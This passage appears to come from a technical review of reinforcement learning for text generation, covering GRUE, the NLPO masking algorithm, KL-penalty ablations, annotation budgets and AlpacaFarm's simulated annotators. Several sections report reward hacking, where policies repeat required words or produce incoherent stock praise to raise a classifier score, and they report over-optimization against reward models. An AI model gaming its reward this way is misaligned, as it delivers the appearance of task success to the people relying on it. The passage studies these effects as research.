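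That is an impressive result for such a small model, but it doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. Leaderboard entries come from different teams, and the models can differ in their pretraining, their input format and how they choose words at test time. The like-for-like comparison is between T5-base with and without the reinforcement-learning stage, and the combined method did better there too. To show that reinforcement learning substitutes for size, Ramamurthy and colleagues would have needed to train T5 models of several sizes with both methods. ToTTo is also one of the tasks where reinforcement learning alone did worse than supervised training, so at least part of the small model's success came from training on the reference texts.

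### CommonGen with METEOR as the reward

CommonGen shows what each stage contributed. The model receives a few words, such as "apron cut hat kitchen sausage", and has to put them into a sensible sentence. The official test scores for models that used METEOR as their reward, beside the two that used no reward, were:

| Training | METEOR | CIDEr | SPICE | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 0.203 | 6.20 | 0.115 | 91.1% |
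| PPO alone | 0.220 | 7.25 | 0.161 | 79.7% |
| Supervised | 0.321 | 16.39 | 0.299 | 94.5% |
| Supervised plus PPO | 0.327 | 16.80 | 0.295 | 97.7% |

The pretrained model mostly copied its instructions, including the words "generate a sentence with". This gave it high coverage but very low scores on other metrics, which is a good reason not to grade CommonGen on coverage alone.

PPO alone also learned at first to repeat the required words, because doing so raised the reward. Ramamurthy and colleagues then subtracted 1 from the reward whenever the output repeated runs of words from the prompt. The policy still wrote poor sentences. For the example above, it produced "sausage in the kitchen on an apron", which leaves out two of the five words and has no verb. PPO raised CIDEr by about one point over the pretrained model, while supervised training raised it by ten.

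T5-base hardly ever produced a good CommonGen sentence for PPO to reinforce, the same difficulty that Ranzato and colleagues had with randomly initialized models. Supervised training gave it examples of good sentences. PPO then raised CIDEr by another 0.41, or about 2.5%, and coverage by three percentage points. It also improved ROUGE-2, ROUGE-L and both BLEU scores. Only SPICE, the naturalness metric, fell slightly.

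METEOR was both the reward and one of the grading metrics in this run, but CIDEr, which was not the reward, also rose. Training on a metric did not guarantee a higher test score on it. When Ramamurthy and colleagues used CIDEr as the reward after supervised training, the CIDEr score fell to 15.50, below the supervised model's 16.39.

Measured by CIDEr, whether reinforcement learning after supervised training looked useful depended on the reward. Of the six rewards tried, only METEOR raised CIDEr above the supervised score, and this was true with both PPO and NLPO. Coverage rose under all twelve combinations of reward and algorithm, so someone who cared mainly about using every required word would always prefer the models trained with both stages.

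The sample sentences suggest that the extra coverage made the output less sensible. The supervised model wrote "A man is cutting sausage on an apron in a kitchen", which makes sense but omits the hat. After PPO, it wrote "A man cutting sausage from a hat on an apron in the kitchen", which uses all five words but makes less sense. One example can't establish a trend, though the human ratings for CommonGen also favored the supervised model.

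### The human ratings

Ramamurthy and colleagues collected human ratings on five of the seven tasks, omitting translation and NarrativeQA. They recruited raters through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, and paid them at least $15 an hour. To qualify, raters had to spend a plausible amount of time on the instructions and complete several trial items without often disagreeing with other raters or differing by more than one point from an author of the paper. Fifty-six people qualified.

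Three people rated each output on a fixed numerical scale for how well it was written and how well it met the task's requirements. The averages below cover 100 outputs per model for IMDB and CommonGen, and 50 for the news summaries:

| Training | IMDB: coherence | IMDB: positive sentiment | CommonGen: coherence | CommonGen: common sense | News: coherence | News: quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
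| Zero-shot | 3.60 | 3.10 | 2.15 | 2.29 | 3.73 | 3.69 |
| Supervised | 3.51 | 3.43 | 4.39 | 4.21 | 4.25 | 3.99 |
| PPO | 3.46 | 3.58 | 2.84 | 3.03 | 3.94 | 3.76 |
| NLPO | 3.49 | 3.61 | 2.00 | 2.13 | 4.03 | 3.83 |
| Supervised plus PPO | 3.45 | 3.64 | 4.14 | 4.03 | 4.21 | 3.97 |
| Supervised plus NLPO | 3.48 | 3.73 | 4.25 | 4.16 | 4.30 | 3.98 |
| Human-written | 4.13 | 3.01 | – | – | 3.89 | 3.77 |

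The raters agreed only weakly. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement, ranged from about 0.12 to 0.31 on IMDB. For common sense in CommonGen, it was 0.225 for the supervised model and 0.002 for the one with NLPO added. The values are low partly because alpha was calculated separately for each model. If nearly all of a model's sentences are good, raters have little real variation to agree about. Consistent with this, CommonGen's highest values came from the poor zero-shot outputs. An average over 300 ratings can still be informative when individual ratings are noisy, but small gaps between averages deserve caution.

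The summary table marks IMDB, the film-review task, as a win for reinforcement learning alone in human evaluation. According to its caption, all conclusions come from statistical analysis, but the results in the appendix don't support this one. Raters found PPO's continuations 0.15 points more positive than the supervised model's (p = 0.59), and NLPO's 0.18 points more positive (p = 0.40). A p-value is the probability of seeing a gap at least that large if the models were equal, and researchers usually want it below 0.05. Both reinforcement-learning models scored slightly lower than the supervised model on coherence, but those differences weren't significant either.

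There may still be a real difference between reinforcement learning and supervised training. The sentiment classifier gave scores of 0.489 to the pretrained model, 0.539 to the supervised model, 0.602 to PPO and 0.611 to NLPO, and raters put the four models in the same order. A larger study might have confirmed the difference, but this one could not, so that cell should have been marked "unclear".

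On **CommonGen**, adding reinforcement learning after supervised training improved scores on automatic metrics, but human raters gave the model with supervised training alone the highest averages for both coherence and common sense. Its lead over the PPO version was 0.25 points for coherence (p = 0.050) and 0.19 for common sense (p = 0.045). Its lead over the NLPO version was smaller and not significant.

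The comparison was a little unfair to reinforcement learning because the raters did not see the list of required words. They could notice that cutting sausage from a hat is odd, but not that the supervised model had left out the required word "hat". The raters therefore judged the quality of the sentences but not whether they used all the required words, which is where reinforcement learning had helped most.

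According to the summary table, people preferred news summaries from models trained with both supervised and reinforcement learning to those from supervised training alone, but the average ratings are nearly identical. Adding PPO lowered the ratings for both coherence and quality by a few hundredths of a point. Adding NLPO raised coherence by 0.05 and lowered quality by 0.01.

The appendix gives a p-value of 0.009 for that 0.05-point gain in coherence, but 0.361 for the larger 0.21-point gap in coherence between the supervised model and NLPO alone. The researchers compared the models with Tukey's test, which uses the same margin of error for every pair when the groups are equal in size, as these were. A larger gap should therefore always have a smaller p-value, so these two values cannot both come from one correctly reported test. The 0.361 fits the other comparisons much better.

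Some of the IMDB comparisons involving warm-started models have the same problem. These models scored higher on sentiment than the supervised model, by 0.21 points with PPO and 0.30 with NLPO, and the paper gives a p-value of 0.001 for both differences. Judging from the comparisons that are consistent with one another, the NLPO difference would probably remain significant, and the PPO difference probably would not.

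The news raters could also easily miss factual errors, because they did not have to read the article, although the page hid the rating controls for 15 seconds to encourage them to. One article in the paper's samples reports that Inverness beat Celtic 3–2 in a Scottish Cup semi-final. The supervised model's summary gave the score as 2–0. With PPO added, the summary gave it as 1–0 and moved the match to the Etihad, a stadium in Manchester. Both summaries read smoothly enough that someone who hadn't read the article might rate them well. Raters also gave the human-written summaries lower average scores than the supervised model's. Stiennon and colleagues had similarly found that people did not think highly of this dataset's reference summaries.

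Across all five tasks, Ramamurthy and colleagues summarize the human ranking, from best to worst, as supervised training plus NLPO, supervised training alone, supervised training plus PPO, NLPO alone, PPO alone and zero-shot. They treat supervised training alone as equal to or better than supervised training plus PPO. By this ranking, people generally preferred supervised training to either reinforcement-learning method alone, and only NLPO improved on it as a second stage, which is hard to reconcile with the abstract's wording.

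They conclude that automatic metrics usually match human judgment once the text is natural enough. Where people preferred the supervised model to the one with PPO added, they suspect reward hacking that the metrics did not detect. This explanation fits the sausage-and-hat sentence well. The mixture of metrics was meant to expose reward hacking, but on CommonGen nearly all the metrics rose together.

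### Training on the metric that grades the result

The main objection to GRUE's design is that only the reinforcement-learning models were trained on a metric also used to score the results. The same objection applies to any comparison with training on demonstrations.

IMDB is the clearest case, because one sentiment classifier supplies both the reward and the task score. The naturalness score also favors reinforcement learning, though less directly. The KL penalty keeps PPO and NLPO close to the original GPT-2, and perplexity measures how probable the text is under GPT-2. The supervised model has no such constraint, and its perplexity was 35.5, against 33.8 for both reinforcement-learning models and 32.2 for the pretrained model. Raters saw no significant difference in coherence among these four models, so much of the apparent advantage in naturalness may come from using GPT-2 in both the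 penalty and the metric.

One ablation weakens the objection. Ramamurthy and colleagues trained the reward classifier on a tenth of the labels and graded the policy with the full classifier. PPO scored 0.598, almost the same as before, so the policy was not merely exploiting quirks of one network. However, both classifiers learned from the same collection of reviews and may have shared weaknesses. Both would probably give high scores to obvious praise such as "highly recommended".

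The objection also makes some of GRUE's results more convincing. Reinforcement learning alone had the advantage of training on a grading metric and still lost to supervised training on five of the seven tasks, so those losses are stronger evidence than its two wins. On CommonGen, CIDEr fell after training on CIDEr, which shows that training on the scoring metric was of limited use when the optimization did not work well.

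The two tasks on which reinforcement learning alone won, IMDB and DailyDialog, are the ones whose task metrics include a learned sentiment or intent classifier. Classifiers may be easier to exploit than reference-based metrics, but both tasks are also very open-ended. There are many good ways to continue a conversation, and a supervised model learns from only the one in the dataset. A description of a few table cells has far fewer acceptable versions, so copying the reference works better. GRUE's results do not distinguish between these explanations.

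A fairer comparison would have given the supervised model the same reward, through rejection-sampling fine-tuning or best-of-n sampling. If PPO beat both, the gain would be harder to attribute to the reward alone. None of GRUE's five methods uses the reward this way. The IMDB task comes closest, because its supervised model trained only on reviews that people had labeled positive. But those labels selected human-written reviews and gave the model no feedback on its own writing.

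The warm-started models also received more training than the supervised baseline. On CommonGen, they went through the same four passes of supervised learning, then 128,000 steps of reinforcement learning. For summarization, Ramamurthy and colleagues tried two settings of PPO and six of NLPO for each reward and kept whichever did best on validation data, but they list only one supervised configuration. More supervised training might not have helped, since models can overfit, but a baseline with equal training time and tuning would have shown whether it did.

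The models were small even by the standards of 2022. T5-base could not reliably turn five words into a sentence without task-specific training, and this largely determined where reinforcement learning worked. Ramamurthy and colleagues link reinforcement learning's failures on CommonGen and ToTTo to very low zero-shot performance. A larger model that could already follow the instruction would produce better samples to reinforce from the start, and might not need supervised training first. GRUE's list of tasks that need this training therefore partly reflects the limits of T5-base.

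## The NLPO algorithm and what made reinforcement learning work on GRUE

Ramamurthy and colleagues designed NLPO (Natural Language Policy Optimization) to make PPO more stable on text. In the human ranking on GRUE, supervised training followed by NLPO came first, ahead of supervised training alone and supervised training followed by PPO. But in ablations, which remove or change one part of the training at a time, the choice between NLPO and PPO usually mattered less than the KL penalty and the initial model.

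### Sampling through a mask

At every step, PPO can sample any token in the vocabulary. Ramamurthy and colleagues suspected that having so many choices was a core cause of instability. NLPO removes the improbable tokens before the model samples:

1. Make a second copy of the policy, called the masking policy.
2. Before each token, rank the vocabulary by the masking policy's probabilities. Keep the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to more than $p$, usually 0.9.
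3. In the current policy, set the probability of every other token to zero, rescale the rest to sum to one, and sample.
4. Score the finished texts, subtract the KL penalty, and update the policy with PPO's clipped objective.
5. After every $\mu$ rounds, replace the masking policy with a fresh copy of the current one.

If $V_p(s)$ is the set of tokens kept in context $s$, the model samples from

$$\tilde{\pi}(a \mid s) = \frac{\pi_\theta(a \mid s)}{\sum_{b \in V_p(s)} \pi_\theta(b \mid s)} \quad \text{for } a \in V_p(s)$$

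and gives every other token a probability of zero. Suppose the vocabulary has only five words, the text so far is "The film was", and $p$ is 0.9:

| Next word | Masking policy | Current policy | Current policy after masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| great | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.60 |
| good | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.30 |
| dull | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| long | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0 |
| purple | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0 |

In the masking policy, the probabilities of "great" and "good" add up to 0.75, so the set must also include "dull", which brings the total to 0.92. The current policy gives those three words a total probability of 0.80, and dividing each word's probability by 0.80 gives the last column.

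The current policy now ranks "long" above "dull", but the model cannot sample "long" until the next refresh. "Long" can become more probable without being sampled, because lowering the probability of "dull" leaves more for the other words. After the refresh, the set would be "great", "good", "long" and "dull".

The KL penalty always pulls the policy back towards the model from before reinforcement learning. The mask comes from a more recent version of the policy, so it can reflect what the policy has learned about the task. Ramamurthy and colleagues think this is the main reason for NLPO's better results.

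The mask also has a drawback. Choshen and colleagues had found that reinforcement learning has trouble promoting good words that the model ranks low, because the model rarely samples them. With NLPO, the model can't sample these words at all while the mask excludes them.

### The size of the gain over PPO

A summary table in the GRUE paper marks NLPO as better than PPO when both are applied after supervised training, on all seven tasks by automatic metrics and on all five tasks that had human ratings. The detailed results are much closer than the table suggests.

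On IMDB without a warm start, one table gives average sentiment scores of 0.611 for NLPO and 0.602 for PPO. The standard deviations over five runs were 0.023 and 0.012, so the gap is smaller than the variation between runs. Other tables give 0.637 for NLPO and 0.605 for PPO, with standard deviations of 0.013 and 0.023. That gap is about 2.7 times its standard error, which would normally be reasonable evidence of a difference.

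But 0.637 was the best result from a search over NLPO's settings. Refreshing the mask every 1, 10, 20 or 50 rounds gave 0.594, 0.622, 0.637 and 0.603. With $p$ at 0.1, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, the scores were 0.579, 0.588, 0.619 and 0.637. PPO is the same algorithm with $p$ set to 1, and its score falls in the middle of this range. Picking the best of several noisy results tends to exaggerate an advantage, and the search used the same validation data as the comparison. With a warm start, PPO scored slightly higher on sentiment, at 0.626 against NLPO's 0.620.

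CommonGen's test results also show no clear winner between NLPO and PPO. After supervised training, NLPO had the higher CIDEr score under three of the six rewards and PPO under the other three. Across all six, NLPO averaged 16.06 and PPO averaged 16.08.

Without supervised training, NLPO had lower CIDEr and coverage than PPO on CommonGen under five of the six rewards. When CIDEr was the reward, NLPO scored 3.96 on it, compared with 6.20 for the untrained model. Raters also found NLPO's sentences less coherent than PPO's. These results fit a warning from Ramamurthy and colleagues that a mask from a model with little knowledge of the task will remove the wrong words.

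The human ratings are somewhat more favorable to NLPO when both algorithms follow supervised training. NLPO had the higher average on all six ratings across IMDB, CommonGen and the news summaries, by 0.01 to 0.13 points. The paper reports a p-value of 0.035 for NLPO's 0.09-point lead in sentiment on IMDB, but the IMDB p-values for warm-started models are unreliable. Without a warm start, the IMDB ratings differed by 0.03 points on both scales, with a reported p-value of 0.9.

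NLPO may therefore offer a small improvement when the starting model is already good. A comparison of NLPO and PPO by another group, with equal tuning for both, would be better evidence. Later descriptions of NLPO don't always include one. For example, the appendix section on the two algorithms in *Finding a Needle in the Adversarial Haystack* (2024) only explains the mask and repeats the original reasons for using it. More recent researchers have often chosen other algorithms. In *Scaling Near-Optimal SFT-RL Annotation Budget Allocation from Small to Large LLMs*, Wang, Verma and colleagues (2026) tested DPO and GRPO, which they describe as the most popular and generally used methods.

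### Removing the KL penalty

The KL penalty had a much larger effect than the mask. Ramamurthy and colleagues set a target for how far the policy should diverge from the original model. If the measured divergence is above the target, the algorithm raises the penalty's coefficient $\beta$, by at most 4% at a time, and if the divergence is below the target, it lowers $\beta$. They tried three targets on IMDB, and also removed the constraint:

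| KL target | PPO: sentiment | PPO: perplexity | NLPO: sentiment | NLPO: perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.546 | 33.1 | 0.564 | 33.5 |
| 0.05 | 0.594 | 33.8 | 0.582 | 33.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.602 | 33.8 | 0.611 | 33.8 |
| No constraint | 0.838 | 41.9 | 0.858 | 41.4 |

The untrained model scored 0.489 on sentiment. Without the constraint, PPO raised the score about three times as much as it did with a target of 0.1, but the text turned into stock praise. The policy's continuation of a prompt from a sober review of Ingmar Bergman's war film *Shame* included "Great Movie! I highly recommend these movies! I highly recommend these movies!" The share of distinct word pairs fell from 0.278 to 0.197.

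Raters, like the classifier, scored the text as more positive. Their average sentiment rating rose from 3.58 to 4.36, but their average coherence rating fell from 3.46 to 3.16. The classifier therefore measured sentiment reasonably well, but its score did not depend on whether the praise made sense as a continuation of the review, so a policy can increase this kind of reward by sacrificing other qualities, such as coherence.

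NLPO's mask did little to prevent this. Once the policy gives stock praise high probability, the mask allows it too after the next refresh. The KL penalty uses a fixed reference, which can't drift this way.

### Why CommonGen needed a warm start

A fixed reference model helps only if it is a good one. On CommonGen, policies trained without a warm start learned to repeat the required words. Ramamurthy and colleagues explain that the KL penalty made this worse because it kept the policy close to a model that wrote nonsense. If supervised training comes first, the supervised model becomes the reference, and the penalty keeps the policy close to a model that writes sensible sentences.

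Under NLPO, the warm start also improves the mask.

Longer training does not seem to replace a warm start. The CommonGen policies without a warm start had 256,000 steps of reinforcement learning, twice as many as the warm-started ones, and still did worse. They also had a looser KL target, 2.0 instead of 1.0, so the two groups differed in more than their starting point, but the gap was large. With METEOR as the reward, PPO's CIDEr score was more than twice as high with the warm start.

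On IMDB, where GPT-2 could already continue a review, the warm start raised PPO's sentiment score by only 0.024 and NLPO's by 0.009. The paper's summary table lists CommonGen, ToTTo and NarrativeQA as the three tasks that need a warm start.

### Discounting, dropout and sampling

Reinforcement learning also has to assign credit to each token for a reward that arrives when the text ends. A discount factor $\gamma$ below 1 gives less credit to tokens further from the end. IMDB continuations had 48 tokens, so with $\gamma = 0.95$ the first token gets credit for $0.95^{47}$, or about 9%, of the final reward, while the last token gets credit for all of it. With $\gamma = 1$, every token gets full credit, which amounts to treating the whole text as a single action.

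Most earlier work on language models used a factor of 1. In the IMDB ablation, this made the text less fluent:

| Discount factor | PPO: sentiment | PPO: perplexity | NLPO: sentiment | NLPO: perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.511 | 35.9 | 0.490 | 37.3 |
| 0.95 | 0.605 | 33.5 | 0.637 | 32.7 |
| 1 | 0.651 | 41.0 | 0.624 | 43.7 |

With a discount factor of $\gamma = 1$, PPO's sentiment score rose somewhat, but its perplexity rose almost as much as it did without a KL constraint. NLPO's results worsened on both measures. With $\gamma = 0.5$, hardly any of the final reward reaches the early tokens, and the policies scored barely higher on sentiment than the untrained model.

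Ramamurthy and colleagues claim only that discounting is "at least sometimes" better, which seems right for an experiment on one task with short outputs. The paper is also unclear about the discount factor used elsewhere on IMDB. The main text gives 0.95 as the standard setting, but the list of settings for the task gives 0.99, which would leave the first token with about 62% of the final reward instead of 9%.

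They found two other details important for stable training. The first was turning off dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training. With dropout on, the training loss often diverged. One likely reason is that PPO compares a token's probability before and after an update, and dropout can change that probability even if the weights stay the same.

The second was the way the model picks its words. Especially in translation, policies got high rewards during training but low test scores if the sampling method changed between training and testing. The researchers advised keeping the method the same, but on CommonGen they sampled randomly during training to encourage exploration, then tested with beam search, which looks for a highly probable sentence. That mismatch might have hidden some of the benefit of reinforcement learning on CommonGen.

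### Spending a budget on labels or demonstrations

Supervised training needs examples of good output, and reinforcement learning needs a reward. If collecting either costs money, it makes sense to ask which is the better purchase. Ramamurthy and colleagues tested this on IMDB by varying the number of labeled reviews used to train the sentiment classifier, and the number of positive reviews used for supervised training. A classifier trained on all the labels then graded every policy:

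| Share of data | Positive reviews | Supervised | Sentiment labels | PPO | NLPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0.489 | 0 | 0.492 | 0.487 |
| 10% | 1,000 | 0.531 | 2,000 | 0.598 | 0.599 |
| 50% | 5,000 | 0.536 | 10,000 | 0.593 | 0.617 |
| 100% | 10,000 | 0.539 | 20,000 | 0.605 | 0.637 |

With 2,000 labels, both reinforcement-learning methods scored about 0.60, while supervised training on 10,000 positive reviews scored 0.54. The researchers therefore claim that a learned reward does better than a supervised method with five times as much data. They add that labeling a review is probably easier than writing one.

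The result is good evidence that a modest number of labels can produce a useful reward, but weaker evidence about the value of demonstrations. Ten times as many positive reviews raised the supervised score by only 0.008, which suggests that a shortage of data was not limiting it. The supervised model learned to imitate positive reviews, which also describe the plot and the cast, and adding more ordinary reviews would not change that goal. PPO and NLPO learned to produce 48 tokens that a classifier would rate as positive.

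The grading also favored reinforcement learning, because the scores came from a version of the reward classifier trained on more labels. The paper has no human ratings of the policies trained with 2,000 labels, and PPO had no significant advantage with human raters even when it was trained with the full classifier.

It is also uncertain whether buying still more labels helps. PPO scored almost the same with 2,000 labels as with 20,000. NLPO improved from 0.599 to 0.637, but its higher score came from the tuned setting.

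A learned reward has an advantage over supervised training because it can use bad examples. Supervised training had to discard the negative reviews, while the classifier learned from both positive and negative ones. *Improving Neutral Point-of-View Generation with Data- and Parameter-Efficient RL* (2025) makes a similar point about training models to answer neutrally, since opinionated text is easier to write than impartial text. In its experiments, 300 examples were enough to train a reward model, and the resulting policy scored higher on neutrality than every other model tested.

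They also found that supervised training of all the model's weights did worse on unfamiliar topics than on familiar ones. Reinforcement learning that updated only a small set of weights did not have this problem, but neither did LoRA, which also restricts how much of the model can change during training. The better generalization therefore seems to come from changing fewer weights, whether or not the training uses a reward.

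Wang and colleagues split a training data budget between demonstrations for supervised fine-tuning and data for DPO or GRPO, which they count together as reinforcement learning. If 25% of a 10,000-example budget went to demonstrations, for instance, a model would train on 2,500 demonstrations and then on 7,500 examples for DPO or GRPO. They tested demonstration shares of 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% on mathematics, instruction following, summarization and helpfulness, using models of up to 14 billion parameters.

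The exact split often mattered little. For two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, 55% to 75% of the possible splits kept at least 90% of the best score on most tasks. However, using no demonstrations consistently did worse than the other splits. This agrees with the CommonGen results and suggests that IMDB is an unusually favorable case for skipping supervised training.

Relative prices affected the results less than one might expect. Wang and colleagues also tested prices at which a demonstration cost up to ten times as much as a preference pair. At a ratio of five, a $10 budget split equally would buy 1,000 demonstrations at half a cent each and 5,000 pairs at a tenth of a cent each. On mathematics, the range of acceptable splits generally widened as demonstrations became more expensive.

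A 10% tolerance is generous, though, because many of the differences between methods on GRUE are smaller than that. If the best split scores 80, any split that scores 72 or more is acceptable. The scoring was automatic, with ROUGE-L for summaries and a reward model for helpfulness, so these experiments don't establish which split people would prefer. The training data also closely matched the test tasks, and Wang and colleagues leave open whether the findings hold when it doesn't.

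They ignore the cost of computing, which is reasonable when people provide the annotations. They estimate that training costs at most $0.0003 per example for the models they priced, compared with $0.50 to $1 for a human annotation. The estimate covers supervised training and DPO. GRPO and PPO would cost more because they generate new text throughout training.

### A reward from 417 comparisons

Ramamurthy and colleagues also tried a reward based directly on human preferences. For CommonGen prompts, they paired a sentence from the supervised model with one from the model with NLPO added. Three people saw the required words and both sentences, then chose the better sentence based on common sense and fluency. This produced only 417 pairs, and the raters' agreement was low, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.28.

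The researchers then trained an 11-billion-parameter version of T5 to predict the majority's choice. Its AUC on test data was 69.5, which means it would score a randomly chosen preferred sentence above a randomly chosen rejected one 69.5% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. This is modest, but the raters disagreed so often that no model could have predicted their choices perfectly.

The new reward divided this preference score by one plus the number of required words missing from the sentence, then added the result to the METEOR score. A preference score of 0.8 would stay at 0.8 if the sentence used every required word, but drop to 0.4 if it left one out. The division was a sensible safeguard, because otherwise a model could easily earn a high score with a fluent sentence that ignored part of the prompt.

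People then compared sentences from a policy trained on this reward with sentences from one trained on METEOR alone. They preferred the first policy's sentences 682 times (54%) and the METEOR policy's 587 times (46%). The paper reports a p-value below 0.01.

That p-value is probably too low. The total of 1,269 is three times 423, which suggests that the researchers counted three votes on each of 423 pairs as separate cases. Votes on the same pair tend to agree, so three of them contain less information than three independent votes. If agreement was about as high as in the first round, the corrected p-value would be roughly 0.03. The improvement is still likely to be real, but the evidence for it is weaker.

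The preference model was also 50 times the size of the policy. Some of the gain may have come from what the larger model had already learned about sensible sentences, and the 417 comparisons may mainly have trained it to use the relevant parts of that knowledge. Training a reward model the size of the policy on the same pairs would have helped separate the two effects.

Both policies in this comparison used reinforcement learning after supervised training, so the result favors one reward over another but doesn't show that reinforcement learning was better than supervised training. In the earlier CommonGen ratings, the supervised model scored at least as well as the models with PPO or NLPO added. The researchers did not report a direct comparison between the supervised model and the policy trained on human preferences.

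## AlpacaFarm: language models as simulated annotators

The GRUE researchers collected 417 comparisons from people, enough for one small experiment, but comparing several training methods on human preferences takes thousands. To make such studies affordable, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) replaced the human annotators with prompted language models in *AlpacaFarm*. They built this simulator so that researchers could find the best training method before paying for human labels, rather than to produce a good chatbot.

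Every method started from SFT 10k, a version of Meta's seven-billion-parameter LLaMA 7B that the researchers had fine-tuned on 10,000 instructions with example answers. SFT 10k wrote two answers to each of another 10,000 instructions. Simulated annotators and paid crowdworkers each chose the better answer, which let the researchers check whether the simulator would have led them to the same conclusions as people.

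### Building the simulated annotators

The simplest simulated annotator was a single GPT-4 prompt containing guidelines and a few examples. It agreed with people about 65% of the time, nearly as often as people agreed with one another (66%). But its labels were much too consistent. A single GPT-4 label differed from the majority of repeated labels about 10% of the time, compared with about 35% for people.

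A reward model can easily learn the preferences of such a consistent annotator, so optimizing against that reward model looks safer than it would with human labels. In the GPT-4 experiments, optimizing harder never lowered the win rate, and best-of-1,024 sampling looked much better than PPO. With human feedback, too much optimization lowered the win rate, and PPO performed better.

Dubois and colleagues therefore added variety and noise. They wrote 13 annotator prompts, five for GPT-4, four for ChatGPT and four for Davinci003, an older OpenAI model. The prompts differed in format and examples, and two told GPT-4 to prefer long or short answers. The simulator also randomized the order of the two answers, because the models tended to choose whichever came first.

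For training data, the simulator then replaced half the labels with coin tosses, which flipped 25% of all labels. The rate at which a label differed from the majority rose from 26% to 43%, compared with 35% for humans.

With this noise, the simulator reproduced over-optimization, partly by design. The researchers tried flipping 0%, 17.5%, 25% and 35% of the labels and chose 25% because it was the smallest share that produced the effect. The 13 simulated annotators did not produce it without flipped labels. The experiment shows that noisy labels can cause over-optimization, but it did not independently predict what would happen with people.

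The researchers evaluated each finished model with the 13 annotators, without the added noise. The model answered 805 instructions from five public datasets, and the annotators compared each answer with one from Davinci003, the reference model. The win rate is the percentage of comparisons the model wins, so 377 wins out of 805 is 46.8%. The standard error is about 1.7 points, so a gap of less than about five points between two models could be due to chance.

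### Several methods, one set of comparisons

AlpacaFarm included seven ways of using the comparisons:

- **PPO** maximized the score of a reward model fitted to the comparisons, with a KL penalty.
- **Best-of-n** used the same reward model to choose among answers from SFT 10k.
- **Expert iteration**, a form of rejection-sampling fine-tuning, trained the model on the answers that best-of-n chose.
- **Quark** repeatedly sampled answers and trained on the group with the highest rewards.
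- **Binary FeedME** continued supervised fine-tuning on the preferred answer in each pair.
- **Binary reward conditioning** trained on both answers, each with a tag for preferred or rejected, and used the "preferred" tag at test time.
- **DPO** trained directly on the pairs with its classification loss.

The first column of results below comes from training and evaluating in the simulator, and the second from training and evaluating with people:

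| Method | Simulated win rate | Human win rate |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 46.8% | 55.1% |
| DPO | 46.8% | – |
| Best-of-n | 45.0% | 50.7% |
| Expert iteration | 41.9% | 45.7% |
| SFT on 52,000 examples | 39.2% | 40.7% |
| SFT 10k | 36.7% | 44.3% |
| Binary FeedME | 36.6% | 37.9% |
| Quark | 35.6% | – |
| Binary reward conditioning | 32.4% | – |

Supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations produced most of the improvement, raising LLaMA's human win rate from 6.5% to 44.3%. PPO then added 10.8 points. Using 52,000 demonstrations instead of 10,000 did not raise the human win rate, so a shortage of demonstrations does not explain PPO's advantage.

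AlpacaFarm includes expert iteration, a supervised baseline that uses the reward, which GRUE lacked. PPO beat expert iteration by 4.9 points with simulated annotators and 9.4 with human ones, even though both methods relied on a reward model fitted to the same kind of comparisons. This is better evidence for reinforcement learning than a win over training on demonstrations alone. PPO had the advantage of sampling new answers throughout training, while expert iteration sampled only once. But Quark also kept sampling and did no better than SFT 10k, so fresh samples alone were not enough.

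Best-of-n beat every trained method except PPO in the human evaluation. In the simulator, DPO also finished slightly ahead of best-of-n. PPO led best-of-n by 4.4 points with people and 1.8 in the simulator, though either lead could be due to chance. Expert iteration trailed best-of-n by 3.1 points in the simulator and 5.0 with people (the paper's text gives a range of 3 to 6), so training on the selected answers gave only part of the benefit of selecting them. The results table lists *n* as 1,024, but another table lists the same human result under best-of-16, and an appendix also reports a best *n* of around 16.

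The simplest supervised uses of the comparisons failed. Binary reward conditioning scored below SFT 10k, and binary FeedME lost 6.4 points with human raters. Dubois and colleagues concluded that methods learning directly from pairs do not perform well, and that a separate reward model may be important. Their results table contradicts this, because DPO has no separate reward model and tied with PPO in the simulator. They did not test DPO with human feedback, so PPO ranked first only among the trained methods that people evaluated.

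PPO's answers were also much longer. In the versions trained on human feedback, SFT 10k averaged 278 characters, expert iteration 458 and PPO 683. People chose the longer answer 62% of the time, and the simulated annotators 64%. Some of the extra length was probably useful detail, but not all of it was accurate. When asked "Who made Berlin?", SFT 10k credited the German people. PPO wrote a paragraph of history that mentioned "Mayor Otto von Bismarck", though Bismarck was never a mayor. The researchers were unsure whether preference training had improved the models' knowledge or accuracy.

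### What the simulator could predict

The simulated and human rankings had a correlation of 0.98. That figure includes models that are easy to rank, such as GPT-4 and LLaMA without further training. The correlation was 0.94 among the six methods that the researchers trained or ran themselves and evaluated in both settings. For those six, the rankings differed only in the order of the two SFT models. This is encouraging, but six is a small number of methods, and all of them used the same base model.

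Human comparisons cost about $300 per thousand. Simulated comparisons cost $12 per thousand for evaluation and $6 for training, where half the labels were assigned at random. The paper therefore describes simulation as both 25 and 50 times cheaper, though its introduction says 45. Hyperparameter settings transferred from the simulator to human feedback less well than the rankings of methods did. The best KL coefficient was 0.002 in the simulator and 0.02 with human feedback, so a researcher would still need to tune the chosen method on human data.

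Models trained in the simulator did not transfer well to human evaluation. The simulated annotators gave PPO a win rate 10 points higher than SFT 10k's, but people gave the same PPO model 43% and SFT 10k 44%. A PPO model trained on the single GPT-4 prompt got 50% from people. The noise in the simulated annotations therefore made the simulator better for choosing a training method but worse for producing training data.

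A simulated win rate in AlpacaFarm is best used to predict how a method will rank after retraining on human feedback. It is poor evidence that people will like the model trained on simulated feedback.

### AlpacaEval and the preference for long answers

One odd result in AlpacaFarm showed how much answer length could affect scores. People gave the seven-billion-parameter PPO model a higher win rate than ChatGPT, 55.1% against 52.9%, but the researchers had told ChatGPT to keep its answers under 1,000 characters. Without that limit, ChatGPT scored 89% on AlpacaEval, a successor to AlpacaFarm's evaluation with a slightly different judge, while PPO scored 44%.

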